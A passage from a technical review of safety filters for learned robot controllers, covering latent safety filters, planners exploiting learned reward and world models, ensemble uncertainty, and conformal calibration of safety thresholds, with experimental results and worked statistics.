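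Without the filter, the badly taught policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4, a reduction of 63.6 per cent, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance less than 3 per cent of the time. The well-taught policy spilled once with the filter and once without, so the filter did not visibly harm it.

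Nakamura and colleagues then replayed one dangerous movement with unfamiliar bags and backgrounds. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, though it intervened too late in one of those two cases. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, but the world model predicted their movement as if they were made of the softer material.

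### Interrupting and correcting

The latent safety filter switches to its backup policy at the last moment and steers away from danger as hard as it can, which may ruin the task. Nakamura and colleagues list this as a limitation. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes a bag-lifting trial in which a switching filter of this kind prevented the spill but stopped the arm from lifting the bag. A filter that made only the smallest sufficient correction guided the gripper to a safer grasp. The share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38 to 80 per cent.

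A filter that makes small corrections needs a more detailed safety model than one that switches to a backup policy. A classifier's output jumps from clearly safe to clearly unsafe at the moment of failure, so the value function learned from it gives nearly the same high score to every action until shortly before that moment. A filter can't use such scores to determine which way to correct an action. The paper proves that an upper bound on the value function's steepness grows in proportion to the classifier's steepness. The method therefore penalises steep slopes when training the classifier, and it trains the value function on actions from both the task policy and the backup policy. The better safety model may account for part of the improvement, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of correcting instead of switching. A small correction can also still leave a robot stuck, as with the wall.

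### Changing the constraint at run time

A latent safety filter has one definition of failure, fixed by the labels in its training data. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a new definition as an image, and tests this with a Franka arm that sweeps sweets across a table with a brush. The user can forbid sweets in one corner by giving the filter a photograph of sweets there, and can later forbid a different area with another photograph.

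The value function takes two inputs, the current latent state and the encoded constraint image. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the failure to avoid. The constraint can then change during operation while the weights stay frozen.

A scene counts as a failure if its similarity to the forbidden image reaches a threshold. The world model's own latent states measure this similarity poorly, so a small additional network learns to measure it from labelled positions of the sweets. Conformal calibration on held-out examples sets the threshold.

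For the main hardware test, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeping movements towards different forbidden areas and replayed them with the filter active. The sweets came closer than the permitted distance in less than 2 per cent of states. Three conventional filters, each trained for one area, did worse because some of the new areas lay between the ones they were trained for. A replayed movement can't react to the filter, so this test measures how well the filter blocks actions, not whether a robot could still finish its task.

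In a car simulation, *AnySafe* was about as safe as a less flexible filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Starting from states where safety was possible, the car stayed safe 92.4 per cent of the time with *AnySafe* and 90.8 per cent with the other filter. But the user can choose only constraints that resemble images in the world model's training data, so a photograph of a broken glass would be of little use if those images showed only sweets.

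### Switching when the safety model is unsure

A switch that relies on predicted risk allows a dangerous action whenever the safety model is confidently wrong or was not trained on anything similar. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses the second case by adding another trigger. Its critic predicts the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that prediction, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. C-MCTS, by contrast, kept actions in its search when its critics gave conflicting predictions about them.

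The critic and the recovery policy were trained offline, and both thresholds were set using 100 held-out runs before learning on the robot began. Only the task policy appears to have learned after that, so the critic was probably frozen. The robot had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. Entering a forbidden region or pressing too hard counted as an unsafe event. Each method had three training sessions of three hours, and the final policy from each session was tested in 50 runs.

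| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task learning without a switch (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last three methods share one recovery policy, so the differences in their results come from how they decide to intervene. The version of SEVI that used only risk did about as well as the older critic, so nearly all of SEVI's advantage depends on the uncertainty trigger. Another test suggests that this uncertainty reflects missing data. In a region where the connector tends to get stuck, the uncertainty fell steadily as the number of training examples rose from 20 to 100 to 200.

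SEVI still had about five unsafe events per hour of training. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, the critic caught 57 per cent of unsafe runs, compared with 82 per cent under familiar conditions. They also report that control could switch repeatedly between the two policies early in training, when the task policy kept making unacceptable proposals.

### How much a few dozen trials can establish

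If a robot fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p that makes this probability 0.05:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. The next table applies the formula to the number of trials in each hardware test, as if none had failed.

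| System | Physical trials per method | Failure rate a perfect record would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | 15 | 18% |
| *AnySafe* | 30 | 9.5% |
| Failure-Aware RL | 50 per task | 5.8% |
| SEVI, final policies | 150 | 2.0% |

None of these systems had a perfect record across all its tests. The latent safety filter's 4 spills in 15 runs are consistent with a true spill rate of about 8 to 55 per cent. The AutoRally car's ten laps without a collision are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent per lap. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, researchers would need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials with one failure.

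The formula also overstates the evidence from some of these tests. Episodes in a training session are not independent repetitions, because the policy changes from one to the next. Repeated runs with one trained filter don't show how differently a filter trained on other data would perform. The trials of the latent safety filter, the barrier version and *AnySafe* are not independent replications of one another, because they come from overlapping groups of authors using the same kind of arm.

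Small trials can still show that one method fails less often than another, as the spill rates do, but they cannot establish that a robot is safe enough to work unattended, when it might repeat a task thousands of times.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The failures in these trials, spilled sweets and a lost ball, did little harm, so researchers could collect examples of danger and repeat a test after each failure. A robot that handles boiling water or works next to a child would have far fewer real failures to learn from, so its safety model would depend more on simulation or staged accidents.

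Researchers also changed the appearance of a scene more often than its physics. They varied colours, backgrounds, cable layouts and nearby objects, and the filters coped with some of these changes. One of the few tests of different physical behaviour used stiffer bags of M&M's, and the filter failed with two of the three. Cao and Bansal got a similar result with their simulated slippery patch. Their explanation is that a value function learned inside a wrong world model can be perfectly consistent with that model, so checks of its internal consistency may not reveal the error.

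The experiments did not cover wear, failing sensors, months of continuous use, or people who behave unpredictably, apart from the person moving the flower. The latent state may also omit some hazards. Mootz and colleagues point out that a filter can distinguish only situations that its encoder represents differently. For example, if an encoder trained on tabletop scenes gives a full cup and an empty cup the same code, the filter must treat them the same way, no matter how many trials it has passed with empty cups.

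## Tests of what search does to a fixed learned model

Developers usually measure a safety model's accuracy on test plans chosen without regard to their scores. A planner instead compares many candidates and carries out the one that scores highest, which may be a plan the model has scored too highly by mistake. Selecting such plans is called exploitation, and it can make even a model with very few errors unsafe to use for search.

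### Why a small error rate is not enough

Suppose that half of a planner's candidate plans are unsafe. The safety model wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the unsafe plans and accepts every safe one, so it is right about 99.5 per cent of candidates. Suppose also that its errors are independent and that every unsafe plan earns more than every safe plan. The planner takes the accepted plan with the highest return, so it picks an unsafe plan whenever at least one gets through. Each candidate is both unsafe and accepted with a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With N candidates, the chance of picking an unsafe plan is

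$$1-0.995^{N}.$$

The chance that the model accepts at least one unsafe plan is about 8 per cent with 16 candidates and 72 per cent with 256. It is over 99 per cent with 1,000 candidates, the number LS3's planner draws in each round. To keep the chance at 5 per cent with 256 candidates, the model could accept only about 0.04 per cent of unsafe plans.

The result depends on unsafe plans earning higher returns. If return were unrelated to safety, the chosen plan would be unsafe about 1 per cent of the time, however many candidates there were. The result also depends on errors being independent, but real errors tend to cluster, because a network that misjudges one plan will usually misjudge similar ones. In the extreme case, the model misjudges every unsafe plan at 1 per cent of decisions and none at the rest, so the planner picks an unsafe plan at only about 1 per cent of decisions. With the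 cross-entropy method, however, clustering can make unsafe choices more likely, because one wrongly accepted plan can shift the next round of samples towards similar plans that the model also wrongly accepts.

### Harder search against a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how much a planner exploits a fixed reward model. The reward model was a small network trained on comparisons of two clips of a robot's behaviour. The planner, MPPI, started with a plan from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, added noise to produce 256 versions, each 20 steps long, and compared them. The main experiments simulated these versions with the true dynamics, so errors in a world model could not explain the results.

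The table gives true returns with MPPI's temperature set high (gentle search) and very low (hard search). The last column shows hard search with the true reward in place of the scorer.

| Task and labels | Copied policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
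| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The largest loss was 76 per cent, on the drawer task with human labels. The copied policy opened the drawer every time, while hard search never opened it in 20 runs because the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The scorer that led to this failure agreed with 97 per cent of held-out labels, the highest among scorers that ranged from 75 to 97 per cent.

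Exploitation does not explain every loss in the table. On the hopping task, hard search did worse even with the true reward, because the robot fell over too late for a 20-step plan to include it. On a fifth task, opening a window, harder search against the learned scorer raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

Held-out accuracy did not show how well a scorer would do on the planner's candidates, because it was measured on different plans. The drawer scorer with 500 labels judged 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopping scorer's correlation with the true reward was just 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

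The human labels failed for a related reason. The person could not tell which clip was better in 55 of the 300 pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose ordered the clips in all 300 pairs by true return, but in none when they used only the pairs that the person had decided. The planner's candidates are all variations on one plan, so the planner probably most needs the order of close pairs, which people find hardest to label.

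Simply taking the best of N noisy actions had the same problem. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, taking the best of 16 actions gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, taking the best action helped at every N.

### A limit on how far to search

Bakshi and Bose also derive how much such a search can lose. Suppose the planner draws one of its N candidates at random, with probability wᵢ/N for plan i. If every wᵢ is 1, there is no search. The distance that the planner moves from there is

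$$s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i}(w_i-1)^2}.$$

Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidates. An error that all candidates share does not affect the choice, so only the spread matters. Measuring gains from the average candidate, they prove that

$$\big|\,\text{true gain}-\text{predicted gain}\,\big|\;\le\;\sigma\, s .$$

The two gains differ by the average of (wᵢ − 1) times (plan i's error minus the mean error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' spreads, s and σ. Some pattern of errors reaches this bound exactly, so a planner given only σ cannot guarantee a tighter one.

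For example, suppose the scores of 256 candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.2. The top candidate scores about 2.8 above the average, but choosing it means moving a distance of √255, or about 16. The error could therefore reduce the gain by 3.2, so the guaranteed gain is negative. Choosing at random among the best 64 has a lower predicted gain of about 1.27, but the distance is only √3, or 1.73. The error can then reduce the gain by at most 0.35, which leaves a guaranteed gain of about 0.9.

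The paper's rule finds the weights with the best guarantee. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, the planner should not search at all. Otherwise it gives each plan a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, with zero for plans below it:

$$w_i=\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\hat J_i-c}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad\text{with }\lambda \text{ chosen so that }\lambda s=\sigma .$$

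Here Ĵᵢ is the plan's score, and the cutoff c makes the weights average 1.

To estimate σ, someone picks the better candidate in each of 100 pairs of the planner's candidates, and the planner uses the share of pairs on which the scorer agrees. If the scorer agrees on 80 pairs, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is 0.81, and σ is 59 per cent of the spread of the scores. If it agrees on 60, the correlation is 0.31 and σ is 95 per cent of the spread, so the planner barely searches, and if it agrees on only 50, the planner doesn't search at all.

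With rankings based on true returns, this rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return. But it also limits search where search would help, as on the window. It can also miss a mistake made by both the scorer and the person doing the ranking. When the same author supplied the training labels and the rankings, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. The other author's rankings made the planner more cautious, and the drawer opened in all 10. The guarantee covers only the choice among candidates at one state, not the averaging of plans in MPPI or what happens beyond the 20 steps.

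Collecting labels on the planner's behaviour helped more than most changes to the search. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 pairs, planned with it, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting behaviour. Hard search on the drawer then returned 834 instead of 504. A model can benefit from this only before it is frozen, as in C-MCTS, where the critics train repeatedly on the planner's runs.

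### From rewards to safety scores

These experiments did not include a safety model, so applying their results to one is an inference. The bound also applies to a safety model, because it holds for any number attached to a plan and any way of choosing weights. Suppose a safety model's errors in predicted risk have a standard deviation of 0.01 across 256 candidates. The selected plan could then be riskier than predicted by as much as 0.16, plus any error shared by the whole batch, which is far too much if the risk limit is 0.05.

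It is less clear whether a planner would come near this worst case. The planner looks for the plan with the highest reward, but that plan only has to meet the safety constraint. Once a plan passes, the planner gains nothing if the model overrates its safety even more. The search therefore favours wrongly accepted plans only to the extent that dangerous plans earn more reward than safe ones. This effect may be weak where safe routes are also fast. However, a single false acceptance can end in an accident, while a somewhat overrated reward may lose the planner only a few points.

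The evidence on safety scores is mixed. LS3's planner exploited peaks in its safe-set classifier when the threshold was strict. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested a more targeted optimiser, which follows the gradients of a fixed world model and barrier network. Younger warns that optimisers tend to find inputs where a model hallucinates "complete safety". But on two navigation tasks, this optimiser's plans had fewer violations than those from MPPI and the cross-entropy method, which drew 128 times as many samples, although the difference was not statistically significant. The optimiser started from a plan found by sampling, and was much less safe without one. The networks were also built to be smooth, which may have left fewer false peaks to find. A direct test would keep one safety critic fixed, increase the number of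 candidates and count real violations.

A planner can also reach a dangerous plan with little search. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues distinguish a cost that the model underestimates from a hazard that nobody included in the cost. More search can make underestimation worse, but a missing hazard can cause an accident even when the planner considers only one candidate plan.

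### Plans that work only in the world model

A safety model usually scores predicted states, so a planner can also evade the safety model by exploiting the world model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often search ends in a plan that reaches the goal only in the world model's prediction. They call such a plan adversarial, after the images made to fool classifiers. Their experiments test reaching a goal without a safety constraint.

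The test runs a planner once and executes its current plan after every round of search, each time from the same starting state. If an earlier plan reaches the goal and the final one does not, the search has lost a solution it had already found. The planner used published world models and did not change them. On the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the cross-entropy method sampled 300 plans per round. Its success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

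The final plan failed on 64 (52 per cent) of the 122 problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven of them lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

On Wall, they traced the problem to the training data, in which the agent moved two units per action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The world model learned a mixture of the two, though its validation error looked normal. The planner exploited the inconsistency with actions that were too large. Early in the search, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. Ten rounds later the share was 44 per cent, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. Retraining on corrected positions reduced the share of lost problems from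 52 to 5 per cent.

The model's predicted cost barely separated failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a cube-moving task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss on Wall to 37 per cent but left the cube task at 16 per cent, because the cube plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

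Tian and colleagues propose a round-trip check. Their world models predict one state for every five actions, and two successive states determine only the sum of the actions between them. A small network estimates this sum from the two predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if the estimate differs from the sum of the planned actions. The check raised success from 39 to 76 per cent on Wall and from 64 to 79 per cent on the cube task, and added 0.2 to 3.1 per cent to the planning time. An alternative that penalised disagreement among five world models reached 61 per cent on Wall.

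The check did not help planners that rarely lost solutions. On one block-pushing task, success fell from 67 per cent to 52 per cent with the check. Replanning can also hide the problem. Under the usual protocol for Wall, which stops each search after ten rounds and allows a second plan, the planner succeeded 88 per cent of the time without the check and 89 per cent with it. Replanning does not help a robot that crashed on its first attempt. The check also tests only whether actions agree with predicted states, so a plan passes if the prediction is right but the safety model misjudges it.

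### When a model must misrank some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable errors are almost unavoidable. It calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies such that the model prefers one of them and the real environment prefers the other. The theorem states that every imperfect model is exploitable under these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
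- The set of policies contains an open set. This means that for some policy it also includes every policy with slightly different action probabilities.
- Neither the model nor the real environment gives all policies the same value.
- The model and the environment do not rank all policies identically.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after form an exploitable pair. If no policy has such a change, the rankings of policies by value in the model and in reality must be identical. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem, because those sets of policies also contain open sets.

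The theorem allows any reward function, including the negative of a safety cost, so an imperfect world model will also rank some pair of policies wrongly by expected cost. This may not matter in practice, because the difference may be tiny, the planner may never compare the two policies, or both may be on the same side of the safety limit. A planner that compares 300 action sequences is also choosing from a finite set. The theorem does not cover finite sets, and the paper gives no general guarantee for them in either direction.

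A second theorem limits the size of the disagreement. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any set of next states. No pair of policies is misranked by more than ε in both the model and reality if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the effective planning horizon. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the planner can plan 11 steps ahead. Planning 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires a model with δ = 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

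### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

Latent safety filters themselves search for the action with the safest predicted outcome, and the world model's prediction may be wrong. In one simulation, a world model had little data on a car entering a forbidden area. It predicted that the car would return to safety in a single step, so the filter rated the manoeuvre as safe.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, respond by counting uncertain predictions as failures. Their system, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state of an already frozen world model and measures their disagreement u. It replaces the failure classifier's margin ℓ with

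$$\min\{\,\ell,\;\kappa(\varepsilon-u)\,\},$$

where ε is an uncertainty threshold and κ a positive constant. If ℓ is 0.6, κ and ε are 1 and u is 1.4, the margin is −0.4, so the filter treats the state as a failure although the classifier sees nothing wrong. Unlike C-MCTS, the filter then learns to avoid anything that leads to uncertain predictions, as well as known failures. If even UNISafe's backup action has an uncertain outcome, the robot halts.

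In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each method was run from 1,000 starting positions.

| Method | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, but it overrode the task policy five times as often. The drawback was greater with a policy trained by imitation. UNISafe reduced that policy's failures from 44 to 15 per cent, but the share of runs that timed out rose from 4 to 28 per cent, so safe successes increased only from 52 to 57 per cent.

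Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a Jenga tower on a real robot arm. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the ordinary filter and 8 per cent with UNISafe. The benefit depends on gaps in the training data. In a car simulation, UNISafe classified states much more accurately than the ordinary filter when both were trained on 50 random drives, but the two were equally accurate with 500.

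### Errors that the ensemble agrees on

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then they disagree little. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that counts as familiar. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, disagreement among five scorers underestimated the spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting one standard deviation of the five scores from their mean raised the drawer return under hard search to 801 with synthetic labels, but only to 261 with human labels.

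*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a common type of latent world model on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a good sign of error over a single step. But over longer predictions, the latent state tended to drift back towards situations that were common in training, where the members agreed even though the real system was in a different state. The model also predicted returns that were too high when these familiar situations were rewarding. If they were mostly safe, a safety model would probably overestimate safety for the same reason.

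*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for another family of models. Disagreement correlated with prediction error at 0.678 when actions came from the task policy, but at only 0.027 when actions were random. This is a problem for planners that sample actions at random, because they rely on disagreement to detect prediction errors for unusual actions.

The slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's simulation caused a clear case of confident error. UNISafe was one of the filters that failed to keep the car from hitting the obstacle. Its disagreement score was about the same inside and outside the patch, because the models in its ensemble had all learned the old dynamics and still made similar predictions.

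Cao and Bansal's own filter instead responds to measured errors, with all its networks frozen. The error is the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. The filter looks for the lowest safety value within a radius around the next prediction. Recent errors set this radius, up to a fixed maximum. Early in a run, when there are few measurements, the filter uses the maximum.

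They tested the new filter on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 replayed runs across all methods. Some replays jerked the tomato out suddenly, and others gave the world model camera images ten steps old. With old images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best other method. UNISafe did well on the sudden jerks, which its ensemble flagged as unusual. In a separate simulation with disturbed world models, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the robot's situation as unfamiliar.

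The method takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, and more of its runs end unfinished. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often accidents happen. With the simulation's settings, and if new runs resemble the calibration runs, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of T steps, which is 47 steps in a run of 100. The filter reacts only to errors that have already appeared in a camera image, so it can respond too late to a sudden change. If the world model predicts correctly but the frozen value function is wrong about the predicted state, the measured error is small, so it doesn't make the filter more cautious.

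## Statistical calibration of the safety threshold

The proofs about masks and barriers needed a limit on the safety model's largest error. Conformal calibration instead sets the model's threshold from the scores of actions that turned out to be unsafe. It works with any scoring function, even an inaccurate one. However, its guarantee is statistical and covers only hazards like those in the calibration data.

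### The recipe

Mootz and colleagues calibrate their filters in five steps:

1. Train the safety model and freeze it.
2. Collect n unsafe actions, or hazards, that played no part in the training, and score them. A higher score means more danger.
3. Choose δ, the highest acceptable probability of passing a new hazard.
4. Round δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores.
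5. In operation, accept an action if it scores below the threshold and refuse it otherwise.

Suppose an engineer has 19 hazards and chooses a level of 5 per cent. Then k is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores, say 0.31. The filter accepts a new hazard only if it scores below 0.31, which means below all 19 others. Each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the filter accepts the new hazard with a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent.

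With 18 hazards, k would be zero and the recipe would give no threshold. It needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, which is 99 for a level of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. That is a lot to collect from a robot whose failures are rare or expensive.

A bad safety model has the same guarantee as a good one, but it refuses more safe actions. If the scores were pure noise, the filter would accept only about 5 per cent of hazards and about 5 per cent of safe actions. The 5 per cent level applies only to hazards, so the risk per proposed action depends on how common hazards are. If one proposal in six is hazardous, the filter passes an unsafe action on at most about 0.8 per cent of proposals. If nearly every proposal is hazardous, this limit is close to 5 per cent.

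### What the guarantee covers

The argument assumes that the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The assumption would fail if the hazards were collected by day but the robot worked at night, or if the safety model were retrained on its calibration hazards. It would also fail if nineteen of the scores came from consecutive moments of one crash, because those moments are nearly the same example. Mootz and colleagues therefore took only one hazard from each calibration episode that contained any. This gave them 598 hazards, and at their level of 2 per cent the threshold was the 11th lowest score.

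The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular set may contain only obvious hazards, and the threshold is then too high. The true rate of false acceptance exceeds 10 per cent if none of the 19 hazards comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of all hazards, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that this particular threshold passes at most 5 per cent of hazards needs 59 calibration hazards, with the threshold again set at the lowest score.

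The guarantee also does not cover a whole episode. If the robot's planner proposes 20 hazardous actions in one episode, the 5 per cent bounds add up to 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. The real probability depends on how the errors are related. If all 39 scores are exchangeable, the filter accepts at least one of the 20 new hazards whenever one of them has the lowest score, which happens with probability 20/39, or 51 per cent. To bring the summed bound down to 5 per cent, the engineer would need a level of 0.25 per cent for each hazard, and therefore at least 399 calibration hazards.

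Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the sum, because each episode contributes one number, such as its largest prediction error. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on adaptive cruise control, lists what must stay fixed for this to work: the filter, the episode length, the way episodes start and the rule for ending them. Putting the calibrated number into the filter changes both the filter and the episodes it produces, so the engineer needs fresh data or a separate bound on the change.

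### How a representation forces false refusals

Calibration limits how many hazards the filter accepts, but the number of safe actions it refuses depends on how well its scores separate the two. Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this comes from the encoder. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is an invented case with three cells:

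| Cell | Safe examples | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

To refuse all ten hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells 2 and 3. These cells also contain 60 of the 100 safe examples, so the overlap is 60 per cent. Such a filter must therefore refuse at least 60 safe examples, and it refuses exactly 60 if it refuses only these two cells. The same counting argument proves the general result for any number of cells.

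A single hazard can change the overlap a lot. If the filter is allowed to accept one hazard in ten, it can accept everything in cell 2, and false refusals drop to 10 per cent. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. A trained classifier can treat two examples in the same cell differently, unless they have the same action and exactly the same code, as the full and empty cups do.

The experiment used a ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The camera showed the block, while the readings of the ball's position and speed contained no trace of it. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during five pushes or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

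- a classifier that uses the latent of the planner's world model, which had no safety labels in its training
- a classifier that uses the latent of a second world model, trained on prediction and safety labels together
- a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, with its own classifier

They finished training every part before calibrating, so all three filters were frozen. The table gives results on logged random actions at the 2 per cent level.

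| Filter's representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards, as the theory predicts, but the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions. The last column covers hazards that exist only because of the block. The planner's latent contained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, but the filter using this latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It still met its overall limit because most hazards involved walls. An acceptance rate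 of 2 per cent across all hazards can therefore hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard.

The refusal rates depend on more than what the encoder keeps. Given the exact position of the block and the ball, the same small classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. False refusals also rose at stricter levels. At the 0.2 per cent level, the rate was 28 per cent with the separate encoder and 67 per cent with the planner's latent.

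Mootz and colleagues then ran the cross-entropy planner with each filter in 150 episodes. They calculated the shares of runs that reached the goal and runs that stopped using only the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable. A run counted as stopped if it ended without reaching the goal or making contact.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
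| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact state, for reference | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The planner reached as many goals with the separate encoder as with no filter, and it touched walls far less often. It touched walls more often than with the other two learned filters, but those prevented contacts partly by stopping most runs. This is good evidence that a planner's own latent can be a poor basis for a safety filter, but it comes from one maze, and each of the two world models was trained only once.

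The planner in these tests was fixed and chose its plan without consulting the filter, which then checked the plan. Even so, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the planner's proposals, because the calibration hazards came from random actions, not the planner. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to such proposals for future work.

A planner that searched against the filter would exploit it, as described earlier, and move further from the calibration data. In the 19-hazard example, if the planner tried 20 hazardous candidates for one decision, the chance that at least one passed the filter could be 51 per cent, even if each candidate on its own resembled the calibration hazards.

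### When a new policy makes the old threshold invalid

A policy that takes different actions also reaches different states, so its errors no longer come from the distribution that the engineer calibrated on. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case in which a correct calibration leads to certain failure. In their case, a barrier controller uses the calibrated error of a dynamics model as its safety margin.

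The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, where u is the control, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. The model therefore predicts change in the wrong direction, and its error is (2 + x) times the size of u. During calibration the policy always applies u = −0.3, so x actually rises and every run is safe. In 90 per cent of two-second runs, the error stays below about 1.34.

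The engineer now gives the controller a margin of 1.34. To keep x positive according to its model, the controller applies a control between 0.84 and 1.34 while x is between 0 and 1. This control is much stronger than those used in calibration and has the opposite sign, so x falls. The error is now between 2.5 and 2.7, about twice the margin, and every run leaves the safe region. More calibration runs with the old policy would not have helped.

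Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's policy. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider a vehicle among pedestrians whose behaviour depends on something measurable, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce pedestrian movements for any density, then calibrate on synthetic movements for the density the vehicle currently observes. An extra margin allows for differences between synthetic and real behaviour. In simulation, a planner calibrated on one fixed set of data had more safety violations than theirs. However, the method needs varied training data and a limit on the generative model's error, and it doesn't account for pedestrians who react to the vehicle's change of plan.

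### Limiting how far a new policy can move

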